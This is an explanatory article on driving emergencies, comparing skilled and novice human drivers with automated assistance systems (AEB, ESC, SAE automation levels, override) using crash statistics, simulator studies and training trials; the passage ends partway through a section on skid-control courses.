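# Skilled drivers and automated assistance in driving emergencies: the evidence, and when a human override should be kept

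## Driving emergencies, assistance systems and override

A driving emergency is a situation in which a vehicle will hit something within a few seconds unless its speed or path changes. For most of the car's history, only the driver could make that change. Cars now have systems that brake, steer or correct a skid without waiting for the driver, and in some cities cars carry passengers without a driver. Does a skilled human or a machine do better when a crash is seconds away, and which should have final control if they disagree?

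"Skilled" here means having measured ability or professional training, of the sort that racing, police and test drivers have. Long experience, such as thirty years of commuting, may or may not make a driver skilled.

### The steps of an emergency

In an emergency, the driver or an assistance system has to notice the hazard, decide what to do and work the controls. Either can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. The grip between the tyres and the road then limits how hard the car can brake or turn.

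The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a manual for US road-safety practitioners, divides a driver's reaction into detecting an object, identifying it as a hazard, choosing a response and starting it. Together these steps take roughly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Surprise, fatigue, phone calls, glare and visual clutter lengthen them. US highway designers use 2.5 seconds to allow for most drivers in most conditions. The car adds a small delay because the brakes need a moment to engage after the driver presses the pedal. The human-factors site Visual Expert lists this delay separately as device response time.

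A short formula turns these times into distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v the initial speed in metres per second, t the reaction time in seconds and a the deceleration in metres per second squared. The car covers a distance of v·t before it starts to slow, and v²/(2a) is the braking distance. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road at 8 m/s², a car travels 42 m before braking begins and 48 m while braking, about 90 m in all.

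Reacting half a second sooner shortens the driver's stopping distance by about 14 m, while braking 10% harder shortens it by about 4 m. Even a few metres matter, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. If an obstacle stands where the quicker-reacting driver would come to rest, the original driver hits it at about 54 km/h. If it stands where the harder-braking driver would come to rest, the original driver hits it at about 30 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the benefit of harder braking grows faster with speed than that of quicker reactions, but with these figures the two would be equal only at about 317 km/h.

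The formula slightly underestimates braking distance because it assumes full deceleration from the first instant, whereas drivers build up to it. Tyre grip limits how hard either a person or a computer can brake, and on a surface with half the grip, the 48 m of braking becomes 96 m. Steering uses the same grip, so a car braking at the limit has little left for swerving.

Engineers often measure how close an emergency is by time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car doing 100 km/h, 50 m behind one doing 60 km/h, closes at 11.1 m/s and has a time to collision of 4.5 seconds, provided neither changes speed. For a stationary obstacle, the shortest time to collision at which a driver can still avoid a crash by braking is the stopping distance divided by speed. This equals t + v/(2a), where t is reaction time, v is speed and a is braking deceleration, and comes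 to 3.2 seconds in the example above. Nearly half of that is reaction time. A system that reacted instantly, with the same brakes and tyres, could wait until 1.7 seconds before impact, which gives the driver time to try first.

An often-quoted set of values for t is 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a signal the driver is waiting for, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, argue that fixed values describe emergencies badly. They collected recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in real traffic, and timed braking from the moment the vehicle ahead was visibly growing in the driver's view at a rate that corresponds to a time to collision of about 5 seconds. In 142 of the events they could analyse this way, the driver had been looking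 elsewhere and looked back only after that moment. Braking began within a second in 141 of them, on average after 0.42 seconds.

These drivers reacted quickly once they saw the problem. They braked in 96% of the 323 events that Markkula and colleagues analysed, and in 90% of those that were crashes. The excluded events include 11 in which the driver was still looking away at impact or closest approach. The sample is biased because it omits drivers who reacted early enough to avoid an emergency. Even so, it suggests that much of the delay occurs before the driver looks up. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 m during a two-second glance away, which is more than its braking distance on a dry road.

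A machine could help here because a camera or radar can watch the road continuously. But sensors may work poorly in low light or bad weather, as Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body.

### From one pedal press to no driver

The systems that intervene least refine what the driver is already doing. Antilock brakes (ABS) release and reapply brake pressure to keep the wheels from locking while the driver presses the pedal. Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to bring a skidding car back to the path the driver is steering. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) goes further by braking when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all.

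All of these act for moments at a time, so SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the "levels" of automation, places them at Level 0, however sophisticated they are. Levels 1 to 5 are for systems that take over part or all of the driving on a sustained basis.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | If the person asks for control |
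|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ABS, ESC, AEB) | Warns or steps in briefly | Drives | The person already has it |
| 1 (adaptive cruise control) | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Hands over at once |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to act | Hands over at once |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives in set conditions | May stop supervising, but must take over on request | Hands over at once |
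| 4, driverless operation | Drives in set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Rides as a passenger | May delay |
| 5 | Drives wherever a typical driver could | Rides as a passenger | May delay |

The SAE levels of driving automation describe how the driver and the system divide the driving. SAE International rejects the idea that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2. The levels do not measure how well a person performs their role, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still the driver. One car may move through several levels in a single trip.

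Level 3 is the easiest level to misunderstand. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. A pedestrian who steps out two seconds ahead leaves too little time for this handover. SAE International therefore counts sudden, time-critical events as part of the system's normal job from Level 3 upwards. The person is there to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it is designed for, and is poorly placed to handle a sudden emergency.

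According to Mueller, most carmakers now sell partial automation in at least some models, and Mercedes-Benz was the first to offer conditional automation to US buyers, in the 2024 model year. Cars that drive themselves without a human on standby are used only in ride-hailing, freight and delivery fleets, and no Level 5 vehicle exists.

### Four meanings of override

Strictly, an override is a driver's input that replaces or stops what an automated system is doing at that moment. People use the word more loosely and tend to confuse four different actions.

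A driver can steer, brake or accelerate against a system that stays on. If the driver turns the wheel against a lane-keeping nudge, for example, the car follows the stronger input or some blend of the two. Some partial automation is designed to allow this. Mueller describes "cooperative steering", which lets drivers make small corrections within the lane without the automation switching off, as a way of keeping them involved.

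A driver can instead cancel what the system is doing and take back full control. Up to Level 3, sustained automation must disengage immediately because, according to the SAE International standard, the person may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. Level 4 and 5 systems may delay disengaging if doing so immediately would be dangerous. In one of the standard's examples, a car in a tight bend hands over control gradually as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged. In another, a car in a fast convoy with small gaps leaves the convoy before handing over, since a human may be unable to drive safely that close to the next vehicle. In a vehicle with no driver controls, a passenger may have only an emergency stop lever.

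Drivers can also switch a system off in advance. They then decide without time pressure, but also without knowing what hazard is coming. Mueller cites observations of more than 2,000 vehicles that arrived at dealerships in 2023. AEB was on in 93% of them. Among cars with both lane departure warning and lane departure prevention, the prevention function was on in only 76%. Drivers who distrust a system or find it annoying may disable it, and then not have it in an emergency where it would have worked.

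Finally, commands can come from outside the car. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car while it continues to drive itself, from remote driving, in which the human brakes and steers in real time and can overrule the automation. In a typical case of assistance, a car has stopped for an object in its lane, and a person looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This helps a car that is stuck, but it seems unlikely to work when only three seconds remain to avoid a crash. A remote driver would need as much time to react as a driver in the seat, and the connection would add a delay.

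Like any other human response, an override in an emergency takes time. The driver must notice that the system is wrong, decide what to do and act before the collision. An override can help only if the driver knows or judges something better than the system does, and early enough to act on it.

### How researchers measure the effect on crashes

The usual measure is the crash reduction, the percentage by which a crash rate is lower with a system than without it:

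crash reduction = 1 − (rate with the system ÷ rate without it)

The figure means little unless it is tied to a type of crash. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator pool data, matches each system to the crashes it could plausibly prevent. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) pairs AEB with crashes into the car ahead, pedestrian AEB with frontal crashes into pedestrians or cyclists, and lane assistance with crashes in which a single car leaves the road.

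The simplest rate is crashes per mile. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) reports that cars with AEB struck the vehicle ahead 6,104 times in 66.8 billion miles, or 91 times per billion miles. Cars without it did so 5,213 times in 23.7 billion miles, or 220 times per billion. That is a raw reduction of about 58%. But the two groups of cars also differed in other ways, and adjusting for model year, state, calendar year and fleet ownership lowered the estimate to 50%.

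Adjustment can shrink a figure far more than that. In one manufacturer's published crash rates, the more automated cars appeared to crash 43% less often than the less automated ones. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* puts the advantage at 10% after allowing for the mix of motorway and city driving.

Mileage records rarely show who was driving or whether the road was wet. A second method replaces mileage with a count of crashes that the system should not affect. A car's own AEB should have little influence on how often other cars hit it from behind, so the number of those crashes can be used to estimate the car's exposure to traffic. In the same PARTS data, cars with AEB were the striking car in 6,104 crashes and the struck car in 25,925, a ratio of 0.24. The ratio for cars without AEB was 0.50. Comparing the ratios gives a reduction of about 53% before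 adjustment and 48% after, close to the result from mileage.

The second method's weak point is its assumption that cars with and without AEB have the comparison crashes at the same rate. PARTS found that cars with AEB were struck about 6% less often per mile, which would make the method understate the benefit a little. Correcting for this by hand raises the 48% estimate to about 51%.

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. More exactly, 95% of intervals produced this way will contain the true value if the method's assumptions hold. For AEB, the mileage method gave an interval of 47% to 53%. For lane assistance, with only 773 crashes among the cars without it, the mileage method gave a reduction of 13%, with an interval from −25% (an increase in crashes) to 40%. The comparison-crash method gave a reduction of 15%, with an interval from 3% to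 26%. The central estimates are close, but the mileage result is also consistent with lane assistance having no effect or even causing harm, while the comparison-crash result suggests a benefit.

Crash records show whether a car came with a system, but PARTS could not tell whether the system was switched on or working at the moment of the crash. The crash reduction measured for equipped cars therefore reflects both the system and drivers' decisions to override it or switch it off. It cannot show whether a particular override was wise. Driverless cars have no otherwise identical version with a driver, so analysts compare them with a human benchmark, the crash rate they would expect of human drivers over the same miles and places.

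Track tests and simulators allow controlled comparisons that crash records do not. An experimenter can give the same hazard to a racing driver, a novice and a machine, repeat it, and measure which stops in the shortest distance. But these tests don't reproduce ordinary driving. A volunteer who expects something to happen may react in 0.75 seconds instead of 1.5, which at 100 km/h shortens the stopping distance by 21 m, about five times the gain from braking 10% harder. This problem also affects official standards. *Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes* notes that current US stopping-distance guidance is based on experiments from the mid-1990s that lacked real-world distractions.

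Mueller points out that many drivers in real lane-departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated. Volunteers on a test track are usually alert, so a trial could miss many of the crashes a lane system is meant to prevent. It could also exaggerate the benefit if the track has fresh lane markings and the roads outside are covered in snow. An experiment can establish what a driver or a system is able to do in a given emergency, but data from real roads are needed to establish how often that emergency arises and what state the driver is in when it does.

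## What skilled drivers do differently from novices

Experienced drivers differ from novices mainly in how early they recognise that a situation is turning dangerous. Racing drivers are also better at controlling a car close to the limit of grip. Neither group seems to have much faster reflexes than other people. Most of this evidence comes from video clips and simulators, where the driver is alert and in no danger.

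### Recognising a hazard early

In a hazard perception test, people watch clips shown from the driver's seat and press a button when they see a hazard developing. Learners in the UK have had to take one since 2002. Each hazard has a scoring window that opens when a skilled viewer could first predict it. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025) gives the example of an oncoming emergency vehicle. The window opens when its blue lights and a narrow bridge are just visible, and closes once the vehicle is at the bridge and the conflict is obvious. The score falls from five points for a press early in the window to one for a late press.

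Helman and colleagues showed 18 hazards from the official test to 105 people who had held a licence for at least ten years and to 73 learners. They scored each response by the percentage of the response window left when the viewer pressed the button. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6% and the learners 48.3%. The two groups pressed within the window at almost equal rates, 86% and 84%, so the learners caught nearly as many hazards, but later. The learners did better on two of the hazards.

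In a similar Czech test, the windows lasted between 1.8 and 6.7 seconds. If the British ones are about as long, the seven-point gap means the experienced drivers were roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds ahead, or 2 to 7 m at 50 km/h. Other tests give much larger gaps. *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* reports that experienced drivers watching clips in a brain scanner took 1.32 seconds on average to respond, while novices took 3.58 seconds. The size of the lead evidently depends a great deal on the clips and on when timing starts, so no single figure can represent it.

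Novices may respond slowly to a hazard because they see it late, or because they see it but don't think it's dangerous. The second explanation has good support. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many video studies have found that young novices look at the hazard about as soon as experienced drivers do, but take longer to respond. People who rate a hazard as riskier also respond to it faster.

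Researchers use a hazard prediction test to measure anticipation without this judgement of risk. The viewer watches a clip that cuts to black just as a hazard begins to develop, then says what happens next. In one Czech clip, a truck in the next motorway lane starts to indicate, and the picture disappears after the second flash. Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues, in *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, gave 119 drivers a timed test and another 106 a prediction test. Experienced drivers did better on both. In a pilot with 21 people, who chose from four possible answers, the experienced drivers were right 81% of the time and the novices 62%.

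*Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016) found the same advantage in three experiments. Less obvious clues were better at distinguishing experienced drivers from novices. This makes sense if part of experience is knowing which small signs matter, since even novices can predict what a car with its indicator on will do. *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions* (Crundall, Van Loon and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of test directly, with 60 learners, 60 experienced drivers and ten animated hazards. Both kinds distinguished the groups, the timed version by a wider margin.

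### Tests that fail to separate the groups

Some hazard prediction tests don't separate novices from experienced drivers. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), a review for the Australian and New Zealand road agencies, reports this for tests that pause the clip and leave the last image on the screen. The pause warns viewers that something is about to happen, and novices then have time to search the image for it.

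Other failures are harder to explain. *A Predictive Hazard Perception Paradigm* describes a Norwegian test that failed to separate the groups overall, although some of its clips did. In *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests*, more than 300 drivers from China, Spain and the UK watched clips from all three countries. The prediction test found an advantage for experienced drivers, but the timed test did not. One explanation is that people who drive in dangerous traffic every day need to see more before they call something a hazard, so they respond late even though they have understood the scene. Raftery and Wundersitz suspect that the timed test may have been a poor one, because the researchers had not validated it beforehand.

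In a test from Singapore, 28 experienced drivers did no better than 14 novices. Ventsislavova and colleagues point out that the video clips contained no clues that would have let a viewer predict the hazard. The test may therefore be more informative about emergencies than the tests on which experienced drivers did better. The sample was small, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. Experience helps drivers notice a hazard sooner when there are clues to it, but perhaps not when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van without warning.

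The successful tests are also biased in a way that makes them poor guides to ordinary roads. Ventsislavova and colleagues chose their clips partly because they had separated experienced drivers from novices in the pilot. Of 31 candidate clips, six showed a statistically clear difference in the prediction version and three in the timed version, though with so few people the pilot could have missed real differences. This is the right way to choose clips for a licensing test, but it means researchers can't use the scores to estimate how often experience would help on a normal drive. The groups also differed in age. In the Czech timed test, the experienced drivers were 40 on average and the novices 18.

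More experience does not always lead to an earlier response. Helman and colleagues cite a study in which experienced motorcyclists responded to hazards later than novices, unless they had taken advanced training.

### Where drivers look

Experienced drivers may recognise hazards sooner because they look in better places. In *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?*, Robbins and Chapman (2019) reviewed 18 eye-tracking studies with 320 experienced and 318 novice drivers. They found no reliable difference between the groups in how long drivers looked at one spot, how many spots they looked at or how far they scanned up and down. The first result contradicts the common claim that novices stare at things for longer, although the studies in simulators and on real roads showed some sign that they do.

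Across the eight studies that Robbins and Chapman could pool, experienced drivers scanned more widely from side to side than novices. This is useful because pedestrians and joining traffic come from the side. The finding is less certain than it first appears, though, because six of the seven other studies that measured side-to-side scanning found no difference. Two of the pooled studies also included police drivers, driving instructors or learners. Without those two, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.01 to 2.22 standard deviations, so it only just excluded zero.

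Training may explain part of the difference between skilled drivers and novices. *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability* describes an experiment in which police drivers scanned more widely than other drivers of the same age and experience. Police driving courses emphasize observation, so we would expect wider scanning if the courses work. But police forces also select their drivers, and this comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of selection.

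Practice can also make drivers worse at noticing some hazards. *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes an experiment in which people watched clips of a junction and pressed a button when they thought it was safe to pull out. Experienced car drivers looked at approaching motorcycles for much less time than novices did, and for less time than drivers who also rode motorcycles. The researchers thought the experienced drivers had looked away before realising they were looking at a motorcycle. If so, years of driving had trained them to check for cars so quickly that they could miss less common vehicles.

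### Control near the limit of grip

Better car control is difficult to detect in normal driving. Verschoor (2022), in *Validating a novel set of driving scenarios and measures*, compared 16 inexperienced and 13 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at Porsche. No measure of car control differed significantly between the groups, but the experienced drivers drove faster and braked more abruptly before bends. Verschoor suggests that more competent drivers speed up, which makes the task harder and hides their advantage.

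One way to avoid this problem is to ask everyone to drive as fast as they can. Van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues did this in *Differences between racing and non-racing drivers* (2017), with seven racing drivers from international series such as Formula 3 and ten men from a university campus. Both groups were about 20 years old, and the racing drivers had raced cars or karts for 8.4 years on average. They drove four ten-minute sessions in a fixed simulator, on a copy of the Mallory Park circuit in England, which none of them had driven before. The researchers switched off ABS, ESC and traction control.

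| Measure | Racing drivers | Non-racing drivers | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best lap, last session | 54.8 s | 58.1 s | Yes |
| Steering speed in corners, last session | 16.8°/s | 12.0°/s | Yes |
| Time from first braking to maximum pedal position | 0.38 s | 1.12 s | Yes |
| Departures from the track per session | 4.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Rotation of the car during a departure | 124°/s | 272°/s | Yes |
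| Choice reaction time | 432 ms | 440 ms | No |
| How rushed they felt, last session (0–100) | 25 | 60 | Yes |

Every racing driver's best lap was faster than every non-racing driver's best lap. But the racing drivers left the track just as often, because they used their skill to go faster and kept no extra margin for error. When they left the track, their cars were rotating less than half as fast as the other drivers' cars, which suggests that the racing drivers tended to run wide while the others lost control and spun.

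The difference in braking is the most relevant to emergencies. Both groups pressed the pedal about equally far, but the racing drivers reached that point 0.74 seconds sooner. For a car travelling at 100 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s², the slower press would add about 10 m to the stopping distance, assuming that deceleration rises in proportion to pedal travel. Part of this gap may have been by choice, because the drivers were braking for a hairpin bend that they could all see coming. A non-racing driver who brakes gently for a corner might stamp on the pedal if a child ran into the road.

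Negi, Van Leeuwen and Happee, in *Differences in Driver Behaviour between Race and Experienced Drivers*, also describe 17 drivers at Mallory Park, apparently the same 17 people, so the results add detail but no independent confirmation. The racing drivers cornered with 0.06 to 0.14 g more sideways acceleration, so they used more of the available grip. They were also more consistent. In all four sessions they began braking about 94 m before one pair of corners, while the other drivers' braking point varied.

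A sudden lane change resembles an emergency swerve more than a fast lap does. Negi, Van Leeuwen and Happee (2019), in *Differences in driver behaviour between novice and experienced drivers*, had 19 men aged 18 to 21 and 18 men aged 25 to 35 steer a simulated car through two lane changes marked by cones. The computer held the speed constant, at between 70 and 105 km/h. The younger men turned the wheel too late and had to compensate with larger and faster steering movements. They also strayed further from the middle of the lane and hit more cones. The older men had more driving experience, but the researchers divided the groups by age, so maturity could account for some of the difference.

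In this experiment the novices steered more than the experienced drivers, while at Mallory Park the racing drivers steered more than everyone else. These results are compatible because novices make big corrections when their first movement comes late, while racing drivers at the limit of grip make many quick corrections because the car is always close to sliding. The amount of steering therefore doesn't show how skilled a driver is unless one also knows how hard the car is cornering.

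The same men also drove round an oval as fast as they could without losing control. On a normal surface, the experienced drivers left the road in 26% of attempts and the novices in 36%. On a surface with 40% of the normal grip, the figures were 32% and 35%. The experienced drivers were still faster through the bends, but they left the road almost as often as the novices. Ordinary drivers get little practice at sliding, even over many years of driving.

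### Quick reactions or good anticipation

Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no clear evidence that racing drivers have faster reflexes, despite their reputation. In one task, a cross appeared in one of four squares and participants pressed the matching key. The racing drivers were 8 milliseconds faster on average, a difference well within chance. A car at 100 km/h travels 22 cm in that time. The racing drivers also did no better at keeping a drifting symbol on target with a mouse.

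The experiment had too few people to rule out a modest real difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval that extends to an advantage of about 47 milliseconds for the racing drivers. Even that would shorten the stopping distance by only 1.3 m at 100 km/h, far less than the 10 m from pressing the brake quickly. Earlier studies had mixed results. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite one in which eight racing drivers reacted significantly faster than ten ordinary drivers, and another, with eleven in each group, that found no difference.

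Ordinary driving experience also seems to have little effect on basic reactions. Lawrence and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Influence of Driving Experience on Visual Search, Attentional Cue Utilization*, measured how quickly 23 experienced and 24 non-experienced drivers could cancel a movement they were about to make. Experienced drivers averaged 227 milliseconds and non-experienced drivers 237, and the evidence for this small difference weakened once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

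In *The Racer's Mind*, Lappi (2018) studied how racing drivers train to find out what makes them faster. He collected 28 racing manuals published between 1959 and 2016 and analysed the exercises in the ten written by professional coaches. He concludes that expert driving depends on a large body of knowledge, which lets the driver prepare for what comes next. For example, a racing driver who knows a bend can choose the braking point and the line through it before it comes into full view. This differs from the usual view in psychology, which treats steering as simply seeing an error and correcting it.

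This theory comes from teaching materials, and coaches may be wrong about what makes their pupils fast, but the eye-tracking results support it. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' simulator, the non-racing drivers kept their eyes close to one point on the inside edge of the bend. The racing drivers looked towards the outside of the corner, then the inside and beyond it, as they drove through. They also turned their heads further into the corner. In an earlier study on a real track, one professional's head movements anticipated the car's rotation by about a second, which is far more time than faster reflexes could plausibly save.

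Anticipation can't fully explain the racing drivers' performance, since they were also quicker with the brake pedal and better at keeping a sliding car from spinning. These are trained movements, and they can be fast even in someone whose reaction to a cross on a screen is average. In an emergency, preparation helps only if the driver has seen the danger coming, but a well-practised brake press could still shorten the stopping distance after a surprise, if the driver remembers to use it.

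### Surprise, time pressure and mental load

Skill may protect drivers under pressure, because a driver who handles the car automatically should have more attention left for everything else. Consistent with this, the racing drivers rated themselves as much less rushed than the others did, even while driving faster.

Celic, Arefnezhad and Vrazic (2024), in *High-speed curve negotiation*, tested the idea under harder conditions on a real racetrack. Eight expert racing drivers and ten non-experts drove at high speed while doing distracting mental tasks. In general, the tasks harmed the non-experts' driving no more than the experts'. While distracted, both groups slowed down in sharp hairpins but not in other bends, and they followed a less accurate path through every type of bend. The two groups did about equally well at the mental tasks.

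Eighteen drivers are too few to establish that the two groups are equally vulnerable to distraction, and the results varied with the task and the bend. A racing driver near the limit of grip may also have less room for a lapse than a non-expert who has left a margin, so expertise could give some protection even if distraction harmed both groups' driving equally. Still, the experiment does not support the belief that an expert can safely do something else while driving, such as think about a phone call.

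None of these experiments frightened the drivers, and mental arithmetic does not show how they would perform when afraid. The police drivers in the eye-movement research watched videos, so their results show how trained officers search a scene, but not whether they would still search it well during a pursuit, with a siren on and a collision two seconds away. The racing drivers are used to competition, but a mistake in the simulator only meant a slower lap. Skilled drivers may well stay calmer than other people in an emergency, but these experiments did not test that.

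The tests also lacked surprise. People taking a hazard test know that almost every clip contains a hazard. In the lane-change experiment, the drivers could see the cones and had five attempts at each speed. Before the drive on the slippery oval, the researchers told them that the road had less grip, though not how much less. On a real icy bend, drivers have to discover the loss of grip themselves, which is a large part of the problem.

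### How far the results apply to real emergencies

Rehearsal improves performance, even in experts. Over forty minutes at Mallory Park, the racing drivers cut their average best lap from 55.9 to 54.8 seconds. In the lane-change experiment, both groups steered earlier when they repeated the 70 km/h run at the end. Drivers in a road emergency get only one attempt. If Lappi is right that racing skill consists largely of knowing the track, some of that skill will not transfer to public roads, because they have oncoming traffic, unfamiliar bends and people who do unexpected things.

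The simulator at Mallory Park did not move, so drivers could not feel the sideways force that helps them judge their speed in a corner. This may have handicapped the racing drivers, who have learned to use that feeling, or the non-racing drivers, who had almost no experience of simulators. All seven racing drivers had used a racing simulator before, compared with one of the other ten, and the racing group also played more racing games. Some of their apparent driving skill could therefore be skill at using simulators.

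The hazard tests have better support from real driving. Ventsislavova and colleagues cite studies in which examiners rated people on drives of 30 to 45 minutes on public roads, and those who did well on hazard tests tended to drive better. Another study linked poor scores to more frequent heavy braking in everyday traffic. A driver who recognises a hazard late often brakes heavily, so this result suggests that much of the benefit of experience comes before the emergency, such as when a driver sees a ball rolling into the road and lifts off the accelerator early enough to avoid braking hard.

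The racing simulator tested a rarer ability in an unusual car, without help from ABS or ESC. In most modern road cars, those systems help drivers keep control, so an expert's advantage over an ordinary driver in the same emergency is probably smaller than it was at Mallory Park. Pressing the brake pedal quickly should still help, because ABS cannot act until the driver brakes.

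## Whether skill and training lower crash rates

New drivers crash less with every few months of practice, so learning to drive makes people safer. But one study found that licensed racing drivers had worse road records than ordinary drivers of the same age and sex, and skid-control courses have mostly failed to reduce crashes. How drivers use their skill seems to matter at least as much as how skilled they are.

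### The first months of driving

*Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2014) followed 410,230 people who got their first licence between the ages of 17 and 20. In their first month with a licence, police recorded 229 crashes per 10,000 drivers. The monthly rate fell to 169 by the sixth month, 140 by the twelfth and 98 by the twenty-fourth, 57% lower than in the first month.

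These drivers were getting older as well as more experienced. To separate the effects of age and experience, Curry and colleagues grouped the drivers by the age when they started driving. The table gives crashes per 10,000 drivers in selected months.

| Month of driving | Started on turning 17 | Started at 18 | Started at 19 | Started at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 204 | 183 | 169 |
| 6 | 170 | 165 | 170 | 161 |
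| 12 | 139 | 137 | 138 | 109 |
| 24 | 86 | 115 | 116 | 102 |

In the first month, the 20-year-olds crashed 34% less often than the 17-year-olds, but by the sixth month the difference had almost disappeared. Experience also made a large difference among people of the same age. Among drivers who had just turned 18, those who had held a licence for a year had 141 crashes per 10,000 drivers, while those who had just got theirs had 212.

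Age makes more difference when starting ages vary more widely. *Comparison of older and younger novice driver crash rates* (2017), which covers more than a million new drivers in New Jersey, reports that people who started driving at 21 or later had much lower initial crash rates than younger novices, but still crashed more often than experienced drivers their own age.

The New Jersey figures are per driver, not per mile, and people who start at 17 may differ from those who wait. The researchers also could not reliably tell who had left the state. Drivers who moved away were still counted, but their later crashes elsewhere were not, so the true fall in crash rates is probably somewhat smaller.

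Practice improves skill, but it may also change how people choose to drive. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, found that new drivers reported changes in thrill-seeking as well as in skill. Crash rates in New Jersey also suggest that skill is only part of the explanation. New drivers there may not drive late at night, and may carry only one passenger unless a parent is in the car. After a year, those who are at least 18 can get a full licence. In the thirteenth month, drivers who had just done so had 158 crashes per 10,000, against 127 for those still under the restrictions. Getting a full licence can't have made them less skilled. More night driving or more friends in the car could explain the increase, but Curry and colleagues had no data on either.

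Drivers with better basic skills do seem to crash less. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, matched driving-test results to crash records for young people in Ohio. Each failed attempt at the road test was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more in the first year, after adjusting for age, neighbourhood income and education, and time spent as a learner. People who fail more often may also have practised less or care less about the rules, so some of this link may have little to do with skill.

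### The road records of racing drivers

In the early 1970s, the US road-safety regulator was considering a "Master Driver's License" that would have given privileges to people with proven high skill. Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, tested the assumption behind it. In three states, they compared the public-road driving records of people who held a national competition licence from the Sports Car Club of America with those of other drivers of the same age and sex.

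In each state, the racing drivers had more crashes per driver. They also had more speeding violations, more of other moving violations, and more non-moving violations such as illegal parking. Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991), a textbook chapter that discusses the study, lists the states as Florida, New York and Texas. It adds that the racing drivers reported driving more miles than the others, but this did not explain the whole difference.

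The racing drivers did worse on all 12 comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent, since a person who speeds will tend to get more fines and have more crashes. The study also can't show that learning to race made anyone more dangerous. People who enjoy speed may be more likely to take up racing, and they might have crashed even more without their skill. To measure the effect of learning to race, researchers would need to know how the same people drove before they started, or to teach racing to randomly chosen drivers.

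The drivers were club competitors fifty years ago, and their cars had no ABS or ESC, so the result may not apply to police or test drivers today. It does show that a racing licence is poor evidence of safe driving on the road.

### Randomised trials of training

Trials that assign drivers to training at random avoid the bias that can arise when drivers choose whether to take a course. Ker, Roberts and colleagues (2008) reviewed 24 such trials, all of drivers who already had a licence, in *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, a systematic review for the Cochrane Collaboration. Across the 15 trials that reported crashes, drivers assigned to education had a 2% lower crash risk than those who were not, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% lower to 1% higher. Ker and colleagues conclude that they can rule out even a modest benefit.

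That conclusion is sound for the kind of education that most of the trials tested. Twenty of the 24 were remedial programmes for people with bad driving records, and some consisted only of a warning letter or a manual. In one trial, about half the people assigned to group meetings did not attend. Only two of the trials of advanced education for ordinary drivers contributed to the main crash result, and one of them taught its drivers by correspondence. Together they showed a reduction of 1%, with an interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. This is weak evidence about the effect of a week of police driving instruction.

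The trials were also poorly run. Ker and colleagues judged that only one trial had adequately prevented staff from knowing or influencing which group the next driver would join. They also found signs that small trials with disappointing results had not been published. Both problems are more likely to exaggerate a benefit than to hide one.

More recent reviews reach a similar result. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* summarises seven systematic reviews of driver education before and after licensing. Education improved driving performance and slightly reduced traffic offences, but it did not reduce crashes or injuries.

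Some evidence suggests that training helps beginners for a short time. Walshe and colleagues describe a 1983 trial in DeKalb, Georgia, in which practical training reduced crashes by 13% over the first six months, according to a 2011 reanalysis. The benefit was gone after a year or two. In their own Ohio data, drivers licensed at 16, after compulsory professional lessons, had 19% fewer crashes in their first year than those licensed at 18 without lessons, after adjustment. But the younger group also had to complete 50 hours of practice, hold a learner's permit for six months and drive under restrictions, so the lessons may explain only part of the difference.

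### Skid courses and overconfidence

Teaching new drivers to handle a skid did not lower crash rates in Norway, where long winters should make any benefit from better car control clearest. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) found that the skid course in the second phase of Norwegian driver training increased the risk of a crash for a couple of years afterwards, but only among men. A slippery-road course in the first phase had made no difference.

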